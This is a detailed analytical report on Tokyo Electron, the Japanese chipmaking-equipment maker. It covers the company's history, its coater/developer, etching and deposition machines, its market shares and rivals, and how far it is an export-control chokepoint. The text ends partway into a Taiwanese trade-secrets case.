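# Tokyo Electron: its chipmaking machines and how far they are a chokepoint

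## How chips are made, and how an importer became a machine maker

Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that makes machines for fabs, the factories that produce computer chips. In the year to March 2026 it had sales of ¥2.44 trillion ($15.4 billion) and an operating profit of ¥625 billion. About nine-tenths of sales came from outside Japan, with China (¥833 billion), South Korea (¥544 billion) and Taiwan (¥500 billion) the largest markets, according to The Shashi's *Tokyo Electron*, a history that draws on the company's filings and early books.

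Governments that want to influence who can make advanced chips look for chokepoints. A chokepoint is a supply step that is needed to make advanced chips, and that few firms can provide, is slow to replace and can be restricted by a government. Whether Tokyo Electron holds one depends on which chipmaking steps its machines perform and who else sells machines for those steps.

### One layer of a chip

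A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 mm across in advanced fabs. It can make hundreds of chips on one wafer at the same time, building them in layers from the bottom up. Nearly every layer goes through the same loop of steps, which Tokyo Electron's *Corporate Profile* describes for lay readers.

The loop starts with deposition, which adds a thin film, such as silicon oxide or silicon nitride, to the wafer. One method is to heat the wafer in oxygen or steam until its own surface turns to oxide. Another is chemical vapour deposition (CVD), in which gases react to form a solid film on the wafer. For very thin films, fabs use atomic layer deposition (ALD), which feeds in the gases alternately so that the film grows by about one layer of atoms at a time.

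Next, a coater/developer (engineers also call it a track) coats the wafer with photoresist, or resist, a light-sensitive liquid. It drops the resist onto the wafer and spins the wafer fast to spread the liquid into a thin, even film. The machine then bakes the film and passes the wafer to the scanner, which uses ultraviolet light to project the circuit pattern from a mask onto the resist. The finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. The light changes the chemistry of the resist where it lands. The wafer then returns to the coater/developer, where a developing liquid usually dissolves the exposed areas, or the unexposed areas with some resists, and leaves the pattern standing.

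Etching transfers that pattern into the film. In a plasma etcher, an electrically charged gas eats away the film wherever the resist does not cover it. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and washes the wafer in chemicals before adding the next film on top.

After enough rounds the transistors are complete, but nothing connects them yet. The fab covers them with an insulating film, etches holes down to them and fills the holes with metal. For each level of wiring above that, it cuts trenches into fresh insulation, fills them with metal and polishes away the excess. A machine called a prober then tests every chip with fine needles before the wafer goes for cutting and packaging.

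The same loop produces logic chips, which compute; DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer runs; and NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside AI processors, consists of stacked DRAM chips. The demands on the machines vary with the product. For example, NAND makers depend heavily on deposition and etching because they stack many layers of memory cells, then etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack.

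Tokyo Electron sells machines for every step of the loop except exposure, since it makes no scanners. Its profile describes it as the only manufacturer in the world with machines for four consecutive key steps: deposition, coating and developing, etching, and cleaning. The steps are not quite consecutive, because the scanner exposes the wafer between coating and developing. The company's wide range also includes probers, and machines that bond a finished wafer to a support and later remove it.

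### A broadcaster's money and American machines

Tokyo Electron began by selling other firms' products. In November 1963 Tokuo Kubo left the trading house Nissho and set up Tokyo Electron Laboratories in the Akasaka district of Tokyo, with ¥5 million (about $13,900 at the time) from Tokyo Broadcasting System. Kubo later said he had lost motivation at Nissho because his superiors never trusted him. The new company had a staff of six, according to its public relations office in SEAJ Journal's *わが社の歴史* (2011).

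Accounts differ on what the six sold in their first months. Tokyo Electron's *有価証券報告書* (2025), the annual securities report, says they exported video recorders and car radios and imported electronic equipment. The corporate profile says the firm began by importing furnaces and chipmaking equipment, and the public relations office adds chip testers. The securities report is probably right, because the firm acquired the rights to sell furnaces and testers only later. The profile's own timeline dates the furnace rights to 1964.

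Toshio Kodaka (spelled Kotaka in some English sources) brought in those agencies. He had sold chipmaking equipment at Nissho and thought the business a poor fit for a general trading house. According to The Shashi, he joined Kubo only in May 1964, though the company counts both men as founders. A week after joining, he flew to the United States, and by the end of the month the firm was importing diffusion furnaces from Thermco, an American manufacturer. A diffusion furnace heats wafers in a gas, either to grow oxide on them or to drive in the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties.

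Tokyo Electron started at a good time. As American chipmakers moved to volume production in the 1960s, they settled on common techniques, and independent firms began to supply the equipment. The Computer History Museum's *1967* lists Thermco among the early suppliers, with Tokyo Electron as its Japanese licensee. Most people in Japan still doubted that integrated circuits would find practical use.

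In October 1964 the firm beat the big trading houses to the sole agency for Fairchild, an American chip company that also made testers. (The corporate profile and the public relations office both give 1965.) The first tester cost ¥40 million, eight times the founding capital. A bank lent the money because Tokyo Broadcasting guaranteed the loan, and the tester went to Nippon Electric, now NEC. The Shashi's *Founding on Tokyo Broadcasting System's backing (1963)* treats the broadcaster's credit as more important than its ¥5 million. The figures support this, since six people with ¥5 million could not have bought that machine. Kodaka did much of the persuading himself, visiting Nippon Electric, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu and taking each firm's head of development to see Fairchild's plant. By September 1974 he could report that about 180 large testers had been delivered in Japan.

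Manufacturing began with the furnaces. In February 1968 the firm and Thermco founded a joint venture, Tel-Thermco, to build them in Japan. The public relations office says production began in one of the broadcaster's buildings, while The Shashi places the venture in Yokohama. By 1970 the furnaces were entirely Japanese-made. In 1976 Tel-Thermco extended the American design with a machine of its own, which Tokyo Electron calls the world's first high-pressure oxidation furnace.

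### The seven conditions

Chip equipment was still the smaller part of the business. According to the company, about 60 per cent of sales came from exports of car radios, car stereos and calculators, which Western companies sold under their own brands. Shigeru Nakayama, a former manager of the furnace division, told Addison from memory in 2005 that exports had made up 80 per cent until 1976 or 1977 (*Oral History Interview Steve Nakayama*).

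Tokyo Electron's export business ran into trouble in the early 1970s. After President Nixon cut the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, the yen rose and the company's profits halved. The oil shock followed in 1973. Meanwhile, large makers such as Matsushita were moving into car stereos, where a small firm had no technical edge over them. Because its goods carried other companies' brands, Tokyo Electron could not track consumer demand, and it was left with large unsold stocks when American orders suddenly stopped. In the year to September 1974, the export division lost about ¥300 million, while the import division earned about ¥500 million.

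Some directors wanted to keep at least part of the export business. The fiercest opponent of a complete exit resigned, and in the company newsletter of December 1974 Kodaka set out seven conditions for any product that the company would handle. The Shashi gives them in substance as follows:

- The market is growing.
- Rivals are few, and the product is not the mainstay of a large maker.
- Others cannot enter easily.
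- The customers are first-class companies that pay their bills.
- The business does not need large amounts of capital.
- The product does not lose value while it sits in stock.
- Added value and margins are high.

Chip equipment met Kodaka's conditions, at least for an importer, while car radios and calculators plainly did not. The second and third conditions, few rivals and difficult entry, are also much of what makes a product a chokepoint. Kodaka wanted safe margins, and there is no sign that he had a larger aim, but a company that picks its products by such a list for decades tends to end up in markets with few suppliers. The company no longer met the fifth condition once it began manufacturing, which required factories and later large research budgets.

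The exit took nearly four years, though the public relations office remembers it as three. Calculator exports stopped in September 1976, and car stereos and transceivers in September 1978. Exports fell from ¥9 billion in the year to September 1977 to ¥3 billion the next year and zero the year after that. Nakayama attributed the decision to the strong yen. Kubo gave a broader explanation, that a firm without a big sales network and a lot of capital could not win in markets that grew so fast.

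### From joint ventures to its own machines

In 1979 the company, newly renamed Tokyo Electron Limited, was still mainly an importer. Foreign goods made up about 75 per cent of what it sold, and affiliates such as Tel-Thermco made the rest. It also modified imported machines for each customer, wrote software for them and kept them running. Kubo said that this work brought its profit margin closer to a manufacturer's than a trader's. In fiscal 1980 it held about a quarter of Japan's ¥100 billion equipment market, and 70 per cent of the market for each of three kinds of furnace.

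Tokyo Electron then repeated the Thermco arrangement with other American firms. It formed ventures with GenRad in 1981 for circuit-board testers, Varian in 1982 for ion implanters (machines that shoot impurities into the silicon) and Lam Research in 1983 for etchers, according to a timeline by BCC Research, a market research company. The securities report confirms the dates for GenRad and Lam. Chip History's *Terry Higashi*, a tribute to a later head of the company, says it was known in those years as the "best builder of American designed equipment".

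Tokyo Electron thus got into etching through Lam, now one of its main rivals. The partnership ended in the 1980s, probably around 1987. Lam took a new Japanese partner, Sumitomo Metal Industries, that year, according to the company history *Lam Research Corporation*, and by January 1990 the former Tel-Lam had become Tel Yamanashi. Chip History's *Lam Research* describes the separation as the origin of Lam's fiercest competition. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to hold back a competitor by withholding machines, since the firm that had built Lam's etchers under a joint venture went on to sell its own.

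Coater/developers have a different origin. The American company GCA sold the first commercial equipment for coating, baking and developing in the 1960s, and in the 1970s makers linked the separate units with conveyor belts, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Coater/developer* (2022). BCC Research's timeline lists no joint venture for these machines. Tokyo Electron was selling them as Clean Track well before the end of the 1980s. Resist is sticky and tends to foul the equipment. Machines of this type often broke down, but Chip History singles out the Clean Track series for its reliability, citing the Mark II as an example.

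In the Mark V of 1988, Tokyo Electron replaced the belt with a robot arm and stacked the processing chambers, so that the machine handled more wafers in less floor space. The arm could carry each wafer to whichever chamber was free, whereas a belt had to move wafers through the stations in a line. In the 1990s chipmakers adopted new resists that needed a more complicated and more tightly controlled sequence of coating and baking. The stacked design suited these resists, and according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan it became the standard.

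Tokyo Electron built its first wholly owned factory in 1983, in Kumamoto on the southern island of Kyushu, and in 1984 it absorbed Telmec, a subsidiary that made probers. When its shares moved up to the first section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange that March, Kodaka asked the exchange to list the company under electrical machinery instead of trading, but the exchange refused. He cared about the label partly because he wanted to hire engineers, who did not aspire to work for a trading house.

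A slump in chips then cut the company's sales from ¥150 billion in the year to September 1985 to ¥84 billion a year later, and caused its first operating loss since its founding. It kept investing, and in January 1987 set up Tel Kyushu, now Tokyo Electron Kyushu, which has developed and made coater/developers and cleaning systems ever since. In February 1988 it bought the rest of Tel-Thermco. Nakayama dated that purchase to the early 1980s. He left the company in 1984, so he may have been thinking of an earlier step, but The Shashi takes the 1988 date from the securities reports.

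### Selling under its own name

Tokyo Electron started exporting chip machines in 1986, and it says it was the world's largest equipment maker by sales for three years from 1989. But it was still partly a trader. In the year to March 1994, its own products made up only 55.8 per cent of sales, and it relied on distributors to sell abroad.

That year it began to sell and service its machines, except probers, directly in the United States and Europe. It had to hire engineers and open offices near customers' fabs, which was expensive, but its own staff could now be present when a chipmaker chose equipment for a new production line. According to The Shashi, its American market share rose from 8 per cent in late 1995 to 34 per cent four years later. In the year to March 2000, its own products made up 94.9 per cent of sales. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had moved it from commerce to electrical equipment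 in 1999, fifteen years after Kodaka first asked.

In 2012 Tokyo Electron moved into equipment for making solar panels by buying Oerlikon Solar, but it left the business in 2014 with an extraordinary loss of ¥47.7 billion. A planned merger with its larger American rival Applied Materials fell through in 2015. The company now reports a single line of business, semiconductor production equipment, and had shipped more than 96,000 machines by 2025.

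Tokyo Electron still builds most of its machines in Japan, which gives the Japanese government direct legal authority over most of what the company ships. The machines built there come from manufacturing subsidiaries in Yamanashi, Kumamoto and Miyagi prefectures. The Yamanashi subsidiary descends from both Tel-Thermco and Tel-Lam through a series of mergers. Production is likely to stay concentrated in Japan, as the company opened a ¥47 billion development building in October 2025 at the Kumamoto subsidiary, which makes coater/developers, cleaning systems and wafer bonders, as reported in Asia Electronics Industry's *Tokyo Electron Completes New IC Tool Development Line*.

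## Coater/developers: the machines on either side of the EUV scanner

Tokyo Electron faces the least competition in coater/developers, which it makes in Kumamoto. In an advanced fab, each coater/developer, also called a track, stands beside a scanner, and the two machines work as a single unit.

### One wafer's route

EPFL's *TEL Clean Track ACT-8*, a user guide from a Swiss university, describes an older model module by module. That machine handles small 100 mm wafers and works with an ASML exposure machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the longer wavelengths that chipmakers used before EUV. A track in an EUV fab does much the same jobs in the same order:

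1. A robot arm takes the wafer from its cassette to a plate where a vapour called HMDS primes the surface, so that the resist will stick.
2. The coating unit wets the wafer with solvent, which reduces the amount of resist it needs, then applies the resist and spins the wafer. Jets of solvent clean the rim and the back.
3. A hot plate drives off most of the solvent left in the resist, which leaves a dense, solid film, as University of Texas' *Photolithography Process Flow* explains. A chill plate then brings the wafer to a set temperature.
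4. Another robot arm hands the wafer to the scanner, which exposes it and hands it back.
5. A more precise hot plate, with eight heating zones, bakes the wafer again. A built-in cooling arm ends this bake on time even if the transfer robot is busy.
6. A nozzle sweeps across the spinning wafer and wets it with developer, which dissolves the unwanted resist.
7. Purified water rinses off the developer and the dissolved resist, and the wafer spins dry.
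8. If the resist needs it, a final bake hardens the pattern before the wafer returns to its cassette.

Fabs join the track to the scanner so that every wafer waits the same time between exposure and the second bake. Light releases acid in the resist, and the acid starts to spread through the film and react with traces of ammonia-like gases in the air. If one wafer waited two minutes and the next waited ten, their lines would come out at different widths. The track also filters the air and holds its temperature and humidity steady.

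The drawback is that neither machine can run for long without the other. EPFL's track has a 25-slot buffer to even out differences in speed. At 200 wafers an hour, roughly the pace of a current EUV scanner, a buffer of that size would fill in under eight minutes. After that, a jam in the track would idle a scanner that cost about $150 million even in 2021, according to *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (Patel, 2021), an article in the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis. Particles on the back of a wafer can cause longer-lasting problems by fouling the stage that holds wafers in the scanner. EPFL warns that cleaning the stage is delicate, causes wear and requires recalibration.

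### Spin speed and heat

Film thickness is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the spin speed, according to Purdue University's *Spin Coating*. Doubling the speed thins a 50 nm film to about 35 nm, and thinning it to 25 nm would take four times the original speed. Thickness also depends on viscosity, so large reductions are easier to make with a runnier resist. Because of the square root, a 1 per cent error in speed changes the thickness by only half a per cent, or a quarter of a nanometre in a 50 nm film.

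These thicknesses are realistic for EUV. Manufacturers design the usual EUV resists for films tens of nanometres thick, according to Cen, Lee and colleagues (*Spin speed impact on photoresist thin film properties and EUV lithographic performance*, 2023).

The bake after exposure is probably the most delicate of the track's steps. Most advanced resists are "chemically amplified". Exposure releases only a little acid in them, and the heat of the bake then lets each acid molecule cut protective groups off the resist's polymer chains, one after another, so that the polymer can dissolve in the developer. A single photon can therefore set off many reactions, which shortens the exposure.

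This amplification makes the resist sensitive to temperature. In one common type of resist, the reaction has an activation energy of about 11 to 14 kilocalories per mole, so at around 100 °C one extra degree speeds it up by 4 to 5 per cent. Heat also makes the acid spread further into areas that the light did not reach. If one side of the hot plate is warmer than the other, the developer removes more resist on that side and leaves narrower lines there. The eight heating zones are there to prevent this.

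### Few photons and thin films

EUV tightens all these tolerances. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the most advanced DUV scanners, so the same dose of light contains only a fourteenth as many photons, as Patel points out. A dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre is about 20 EUV photons per square nanometre. A square 10 nm on each side receives about 2,000 photons, and chance makes that number vary by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), or 2 per cent. With DUV light the variation would be about 0.6 per cent. The film absorbs only some of the photons, so the real variation is larger. It causes ragged lines and, occasionally, a hole that fails to open. A fab can raise the dose to reduce the effect, but then the scanner exposes fewer wafers per hour.

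EUV films also have to be thin, because surface tension pulls tall, narrow lines of resist together as the rinse dries between them, and they collapse. In 2021 this was becoming a problem for lines about 28 nm apart, centre to centre, the tightest wiring in TSMC's chips at the time. Tokyo Electron had a new solvent rinse that it expected to work down to about 24 nm. Thinner films absorb even fewer photons, though, and give less protection during etching. Unevenness also matters more, since an error of 1 nm is 1 per cent of a 100 nm film but almost 3 per cent of a 35 nm film.

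Defects add up quickly under these conditions. Tokyo Electron claimed in 2021 that it had reached 0.1 defects per square centimetre with one new resist, which is about 70 defects on a 300 mm wafer. Patel expected TSMC's next process to use EUV more than 20 times per wafer.

The new resist was a metal-oxide resist, a type containing metal atoms, usually tin, that absorb EUV more strongly than the carbon and oxygen in ordinary resists. Metal-oxide resists also withstand etching better, so a thinner film is enough. Inpria, spun out of Oregon State University in 2007, developed them, and the Japanese resist maker JSR bought the company in 2021. Because the resist goes on as a liquid, Tokyo Electron's existing EUV tracks can apply it after a fairly cheap upgrade. Tokyo Electron and JSR said that a new bake would cut the dose by 38 per cent. Stray metal can contaminate other machines in the fab,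 so the track must clean the rim and back of each wafer thoroughly.

High-NA EUV scanners have a wider optical opening, with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. This reduces the smallest feature they can print to about 60 per cent of its former size. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the aperture, to about 36 per cent. Resist films therefore have to be thinner still, which makes metal-containing resists more attractive and gives chipmakers a reason to reconsider how they apply and develop resist.

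### Demand for tracks and the 91 per cent share

Logic makers use EUV for their densest layers: parts of the transistors, the contacts to them and the lowest levels of wiring. DRAM makers adopted it later and for fewer layers, though the number is growing. NAND makers have not needed it because they gain density by stacking cells. Even in advanced logic, most exposures still use DUV. Patel counted more than 70 lithography steps on a leading-edge wafer, so about 50 would be DUV steps, which also need coating and developing.

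Orders for tracks therefore rise with orders for both kinds of scanner. ASML had a record $13 billion quarter and expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Tokyo Electron expects its coater/developer sales to grow by more than 50 per cent in the year to March 2027 (Envalith, *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report*, 2026).

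The same report puts Tokyo Electron's share of the world coater/developer market at 91 per cent in calendar 2025, which is the company's own figure. Envalith, a research firm, wrote the report at Tokyo Electron's request after a results briefing on 30 April 2026, and states that it did not verify what the company told it. The 100 per cent figure for EUV also comes from the company. Tokyo Electron's profile in a Chinese trade newspaper in March 2026 gave its share of the coater/developer market as 92 per cent overall for 2024 and 100 per cent for EUV. The EUV claim is at least consistent over time, since Patel reported the same share in 2021 and found a Tokyo Electron track next to every ASML EUV scanner.

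Envalith does not explain how Tokyo Electron measured the 91 per cent. Market researchers usually count revenue, as Gartner (2016) did when it ranked equipment makers by their revenue from shipments in a calendar year. Tokyo Electron probably does something similar, because its presentations take their market totals from the research firm TechInsights (Toda, 2024). If so, 91 per cent is a share of one year's spending and does not directly measure how many tracks are in use. Advanced tracks cost more than simple ones, so the company's share of machines sold is probably lower.

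Tokyo Electron's claim to a 100 per cent share in EUV covers coater/developers in volume production, and a machine that applies resist without liquid may not count as one. A rival with such a machine could take EUV layers away from Tokyo Electron while the claim remained true.

### Why chipmakers stay

A chipmaker has to judge a track together with the scanner and the resist, because the pattern depends on both as well as on the track's bakes. Tokyo Electron has worked on this combination since the early days of EUV. Long before EUV reached production, one of its tracks was running inline with an experimental ASML scanner at imec, a research centre in Belgium. Resist makers have worked with the company for decades, and JSR and Inpria developed metal-oxide processes on its machines. ASML is also building closer ties in Japan. Its Japanese subsidiary plans to grow from about 500 employees to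 700 by 2030, partly to work with local suppliers of materials and parts and to support high-NA customers, according to TECH+'s *ASMLジャパン設立25周年、日本市場の売上高が全体の5％に到達* (2026). A newcomer would need scanner time and the attention of resist makers, both of which are scarce.

When a combination works, the chipmaker adopts it as the process of record, the approved machine and recipe for one production step, and seldom changes it once volume production starts. A change would require months of running test wafers, and the saving would be small compared with the possible loss. In 2019 a problem with resist at one TSMC fab cost the company $550 million, according to Patel. The resist caused that loss, but a bad track could also ruin wafers at the same step.

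Tokyo Electron also benefits from its installed base, the machines already working at customers. Fabs have staff who know the Clean Track, as well as stocks of parts and recipes written for it, and they can often upgrade a machine instead of replacing it. In the year to March 2026 the company earned ¥626 billion, 16 per cent more than the year before, from parts, servicing and upgrades for all types of its machines and from sales of used ones.

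All of this protects Tokyo Electron best at existing steps. A rival has its best chance when a new generation of chips needs a new kind of resist, because the chipmaker has to run tests anyway.

### The challengers in 2026

SCREEN, a Japanese company better known for its cleaning machines, sells the most direct substitute. It still offered several coat/develop tracks in November 2025 (SCREEN Semiconductor Solutions, 2025). In 2006 it formed a joint venture, Sokudo, with Applied Materials, then the largest equipment maker, to sell coater/developers. Yet in 2025 it shared the remaining 9 per cent of the market with firms such as SEMES of South Korea, SUSS MicroTec of Germany and Kingsemi of China, all listed in MarketPublishers' *Global Coater and Developer for Wafer Processing Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report* (2025). If Tokyo Electron's EUV claim is right, SCREEN has no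 track in EUV volume production, but its experience building the machines would give it a head start over a newcomer.

Lam Research is a more serious threat because its machines apply and develop resist without liquid. Its dry resist, introduced in 2020 and sold as Aether, is a thin film containing metal, deposited by chemical vapour deposition. After exposure, a dry process removes the unwanted resist, so there is no liquid whose surface tension could pull the lines over. Lam said dry resist would halve the EUV dose. In 2021 Patel thought it would win at the smallest sizes if all else was equal, but noted that Lam was comparing its future process with the wet processes fabs were already running.

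Lam has since won customers, mostly in memory. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, first chose dry resist as the development tool of record for two steps in advanced DRAM, according to Semiconductor Digest. Semiconductor Digest also reported Lam's January 2025 announcement that an unnamed leading memory maker had made Aether its production tool of record for its most advanced DRAM. This is a much stronger commitment because it means the tool is approved for chips that the customer will sell. Lam did not say how many layers or wafers were involved, so Tokyo Electron's loss could still be small.

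In logic, dry resist is further from production. Imec qualified it in January 2025 for printing wiring at a 28 nm pitch in chips of the 2 nm generation and beyond, according to TechPowerUp's *Lam Research Establishes 28nm Pitch in High-Resolution Patterning Through Dry Photoresist Technology*. In March 2026, IBM (2026) announced joint research with Lam to build complete process flows for future logic chips using dry resist and high-NA EUV. The agreement runs for five years, according to 3DTested's *IBM and Lam team up on High-NA EUV*, so dry resist is unlikely to displace many tracks in logic soon.

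JSR's behaviour may be a better guide to where the industry expects this to go. In September 2025 JSR and Inpria, Tokyo Electron's partners in metal-oxide resists, signed a cross-licensing agreement with Lam that covers those resists and Lam's dry technology. JSR and Inpria evidently want to be able to sell resist whichever method chipmakers adopt. Tokyo Electron is still improving the wet route, and presented a new method called "ultimate wet development" at its 2025 investor day, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Investor Day 2025 summary*.

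Chinese makers are much further behind at the leading edge. Kingsemi is an established producer of tracks, but ACM Research has published clearer milestones. It completed tests of a track for ArF light (193 nm) on a Chinese customer's demonstration line in late 2024, and in September 2025 it shipped its first track for KrF light (248 nm) to a Chinese logic fab, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ACM Research delivers first Ultra Lith KrF track system*. ACM's machine is newer and surely better than EPFL's old ACT-8, but the ACT-8 also works with KrF resists, which gives an idea of how far ACM is from EUV.

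Tokyo Electron's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, told investors in April 2025 that Chinese equipment makers were gaining share within China in commodity machines (AllMind, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* transcript). Two months later he said that the company's lead over them was widening, partly because it works so closely with contract chipmakers (Bloomberg, *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up*, 2025). Kawai has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was speaking about the company's machines in general, but both statements fit what is known about tracks. ACM and Kingsemi can learn on DUV lines in China and will probably take orders there for older types of chip.

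A Chinese company has little chance to develop and prove an EUV track without an EUV scanner in production nearby. Export controls keep ASML's EUV scanners out of China. The Chinese scanner maker SMEE was still verifying a 28 nm DUV machine in June 2026, according to TrendForce (2026).

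## Etching, deposition and cleaning: lines with strong rivals

Among its main products, Tokyo Electron dominates only coater/developers. In etching, deposition and cleaning, it faces rivals that sell as much as it does or more, and its strength varies a good deal from step to step.

### Etching downwards and sideways

A plasma etcher holds a wafer in a vacuum chamber and feeds in a gas, often containing fluorine or chlorine. A strong electric field knocks electrons off some molecules and breaks others apart, producing charged ions and neutral, highly reactive fragments called radicals. A voltage pulls the ions straight down, so they hit the floor of a hole and mostly miss its walls. The radicals drift in all directions but react much faster where ions strike. Many recipes also leave a thin polymer on the walls to protect them. The hole therefore gets deeper without getting much wider, which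 engineers call anisotropic etching.

Some steps need isotropic etching, which removes material in all directions. Chipmakers are adopting gate-all-around transistors at about the 2 nm generation. In this design, the gate wraps around thin horizontal sheets of silicon. To make these transistors, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts the stack into strips. It then has to remove the silicon-germanium from between the silicon sheets, where ions from above cannot reach.

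The etch also has to be selective, removing one material while barely touching the other. Suppose it must travel 15 nm sideways between silicon sheets 5 nm thick. If it removes silicon-germanium 100 times as fast as silicon, each exposed face of a sheet loses at most 0.15 nm. At 10 times as fast, a sheet could lose up to 1.5 nm from the top and another 1.5 nm from the bottom, more than half its thickness.

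Tokyo Electron's engineers have worked on isotropic etching for years. Joy, Voronin and colleagues (2017), in *Anisotropic and Selective Isotropic Etching of Si / SiGe Multilayers*, noted that flat transistors had relied more on anisotropic etching and that three-dimensional ones would need more isotropic etching. One approach uses no plasma near the wafer. A gas reacts with the surface to form a solid, which heat then turns into vapour. Chen, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Selective Chemical Dry Etch for Oxide and Si-based Material*, described a machine with a separate chamber for the chemical reaction, to avoid damaging the wafer. The company also sells the *Certas Leaga*, a plasma-free gas etcher for isotropic steps in three-dimensional structures.

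### A 23 per cent share, and some much larger ones

Tokyo Electron had 23 per cent of the world market for dry etch machines in 2025, down about 0.9 percentage points from 2024, according to Envalith. The reasons given were a change in customer mix and regulations that shifted delivery dates. Lam Research is well ahead. In 2022 it had roughly half of a market worth more than $20 billion, and Tokyo Electron was second, according to Yole Group's *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research*.

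Two sources give Tokyo Electron larger shares of particular types of etching. The Shashi puts the company's share of dielectric etch in 2024 at 60 per cent. Dielectrics are insulators such as silicon oxide, and makers sell different etchers for them than for silicon and metals. Envalith puts the company's share of isotropic etch for gate-all-around transistors at 100 per cent.

These can coexist with 23 per cent because "dry etch" combines dozens of steps. In 2023, for example, the market for machines that etch the memory holes in NAND was worth $500 million by Tokyo Electron's estimate, and Lam had all of it. That was about 2.5 per cent of what chipmakers had spent on etchers the year before, yet no one could make advanced NAND without that step. A company's share of a single step can therefore matter far more for a chokepoint than its share of the whole market.

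The 60 per cent figure is hard to confirm. The Shashi lists the company's results briefings among its references but does not tie the figure to any of them. When Kawai presented the results for the year to March 2025, he said that the etch share had risen by 6 points but gave no number for dielectric etch, according to the AllMind transcript. Tokyo Electron had about 24 per cent of the whole dry etch market in 2024. Because it also sells other etchers, it could have had 60 per cent of dielectric etch only if that made up less than 40 per cent of the market. NAND makers, which use Lam's machines to etch their deepest dielectric holes, spent little in 2024, and this would have raised Tokyo Electron's share. But the figure probably refers to a narrower group of steps, perhaps those for wiring. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026), based on an interview with the company's head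 of investor relations, describes the company's share of wiring etch as "commanding".

The claim of 100 per cent in gate-all-around comes from research the company commissioned, and Envalith does not specify which of the several isotropic steps it covers. Other tools can do related work. Izawa, Morimoto and Shinoda (2025) etched silicon and silicon-germanium nanosheets for 2 nm transistors with a microwave plasma machine, and removed silicon nitride from nanometre-scale gaps with a dry chemical tool. Hitachi High-Tech sells both types of machine, and Lam and Applied Materials also have selective etchers. Tokyo Electron may well have won every production order for one step so far, but chipmakers could turn to other suppliers.

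The evidence for a strong Tokyo Electron position is strongest in DRAM etching. Each memory cell stores its charge in a tall, thin capacitor, and the fab has to etch a deep, narrow hole for it. Kawai called this the hardest process in DRAM production and told investors that Tokyo Electron had won 100 per cent of the production processes of record at its major customers. The step also matters for AI processors because they use HBM, a type of DRAM.

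### Cold etching for NAND

The memory holes in NAND are about 100 nm wide and can be 10 micrometres deep, a hundred times their width. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* says there are billions of them. The etch slows as a hole deepens because less of the reactive gas reaches the bottom. Meanwhile, the radicals keep etching the walls, and the hole can bulge in the middle or twist.

Cooling the wafer helps with both problems. Tomura explains in *State-of-the-art plasma etch process and technologies for high aspect ratio pattern* that cold suppresses the spontaneous reaction at the walls and makes more radicals stick to the surface, while a gas of light molecules travels down the hole more easily. The ions still supply the energy for the reaction at the bottom. Hydrogen fluoride produces water when it etches silicon oxide, and at very low temperatures both compounds can stay on the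 surface, where together they seem to speed up the reaction. Nagoya University researchers studied this mechanism with Tokyo Electron Miyagi, the subsidiary that develops and makes the company's plasma etchers.

In June 2023 Tokyo Electron announced a process that had etched holes 10 micrometres deep in 33 minutes, for NAND with more than 400 layers, and cut global warming potential by 84 per cent (TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND*). The machine works at −70°C, while existing ones usually run at 0 to 30°C, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Plans to Manufacture 3D NAND over 400 Layers at -70°C* (2024). Tokyo Electron says it etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional machines.

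The speed matters because each wafer spends so long in the chamber. At 33 minutes per wafer, one chamber running nonstop would process about 1,300 wafers a month. A fab making 100,000 wafers a month would need at least 76 chambers for a single pass through this step. At the conventional rate, it would need about 190.

Tokyo Electron also said that it had brought dielectric etching into the cryogenic range for the first time. But Lam Research says its own cryogenic etching has been in volume production since 2019, so the two companies may define "cryogenic" differently. When Lam introduced the third generation of its technology in 2024, it had more than 7,500 chambers in NAND production, nearly 1,000 of them cryogenic. Its customers had already made five million wafers with cryogenic etching, and Lam claimed that the new version etched more than twice as fast as conventional etching, according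 to TechPowerUp. Tokyo Electron's 2.5-fold advantage is therefore over older machines and is weak evidence of how it compares with Lam's latest.

Orders for the new etching machine have come slowly. Yole Group reported that, after the 2023 announcement, Kawai expected adoption in two to three years and one analyst saw a good chance that Tokyo Electron would take the entire market. In *Tokyo Electron to ship new etching equipment aimed at NAND in 2025*, Roh (2024) reported that the first shipments would come in 2025. SK hynix sent test wafers to Japan. In April 2025 Kawai said that one customer had adopted the machine for memory holes and that this had contributed to sales. But the March 2026 interview report gives Tokyo Electron's previous share of this step as zero and 2026 as the start of the machine's introduction. The customer may have bought one or two machines for a development line,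 which would bring in revenue without a measurable share of production.

No volume order for the machine appears to have become public by late 2026. This may be partly because it is meant for chips with more than 400 layers, while the NAND that Kioxia and SanDisk demonstrated in August 2026 has 332 (Shilov, 2026, *Kioxia and Sandisk demonstrate the world's highest-density 3D NAND flash*). Tokyo Electron has done better in another NAND step, cutting the long slits that divide the stack into blocks, where it won new processes of record in the year to March 2025.

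### The TSMC trade-secrets case

A criminal case in Taiwan shows how much a supplier gains from having its etching machines used at TSMC. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential files about etching machines and photographed the files. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etchers and qualify them for TSMC's 2 nm production (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC noticed unusual access to the files and went to the authorities in July 2025.

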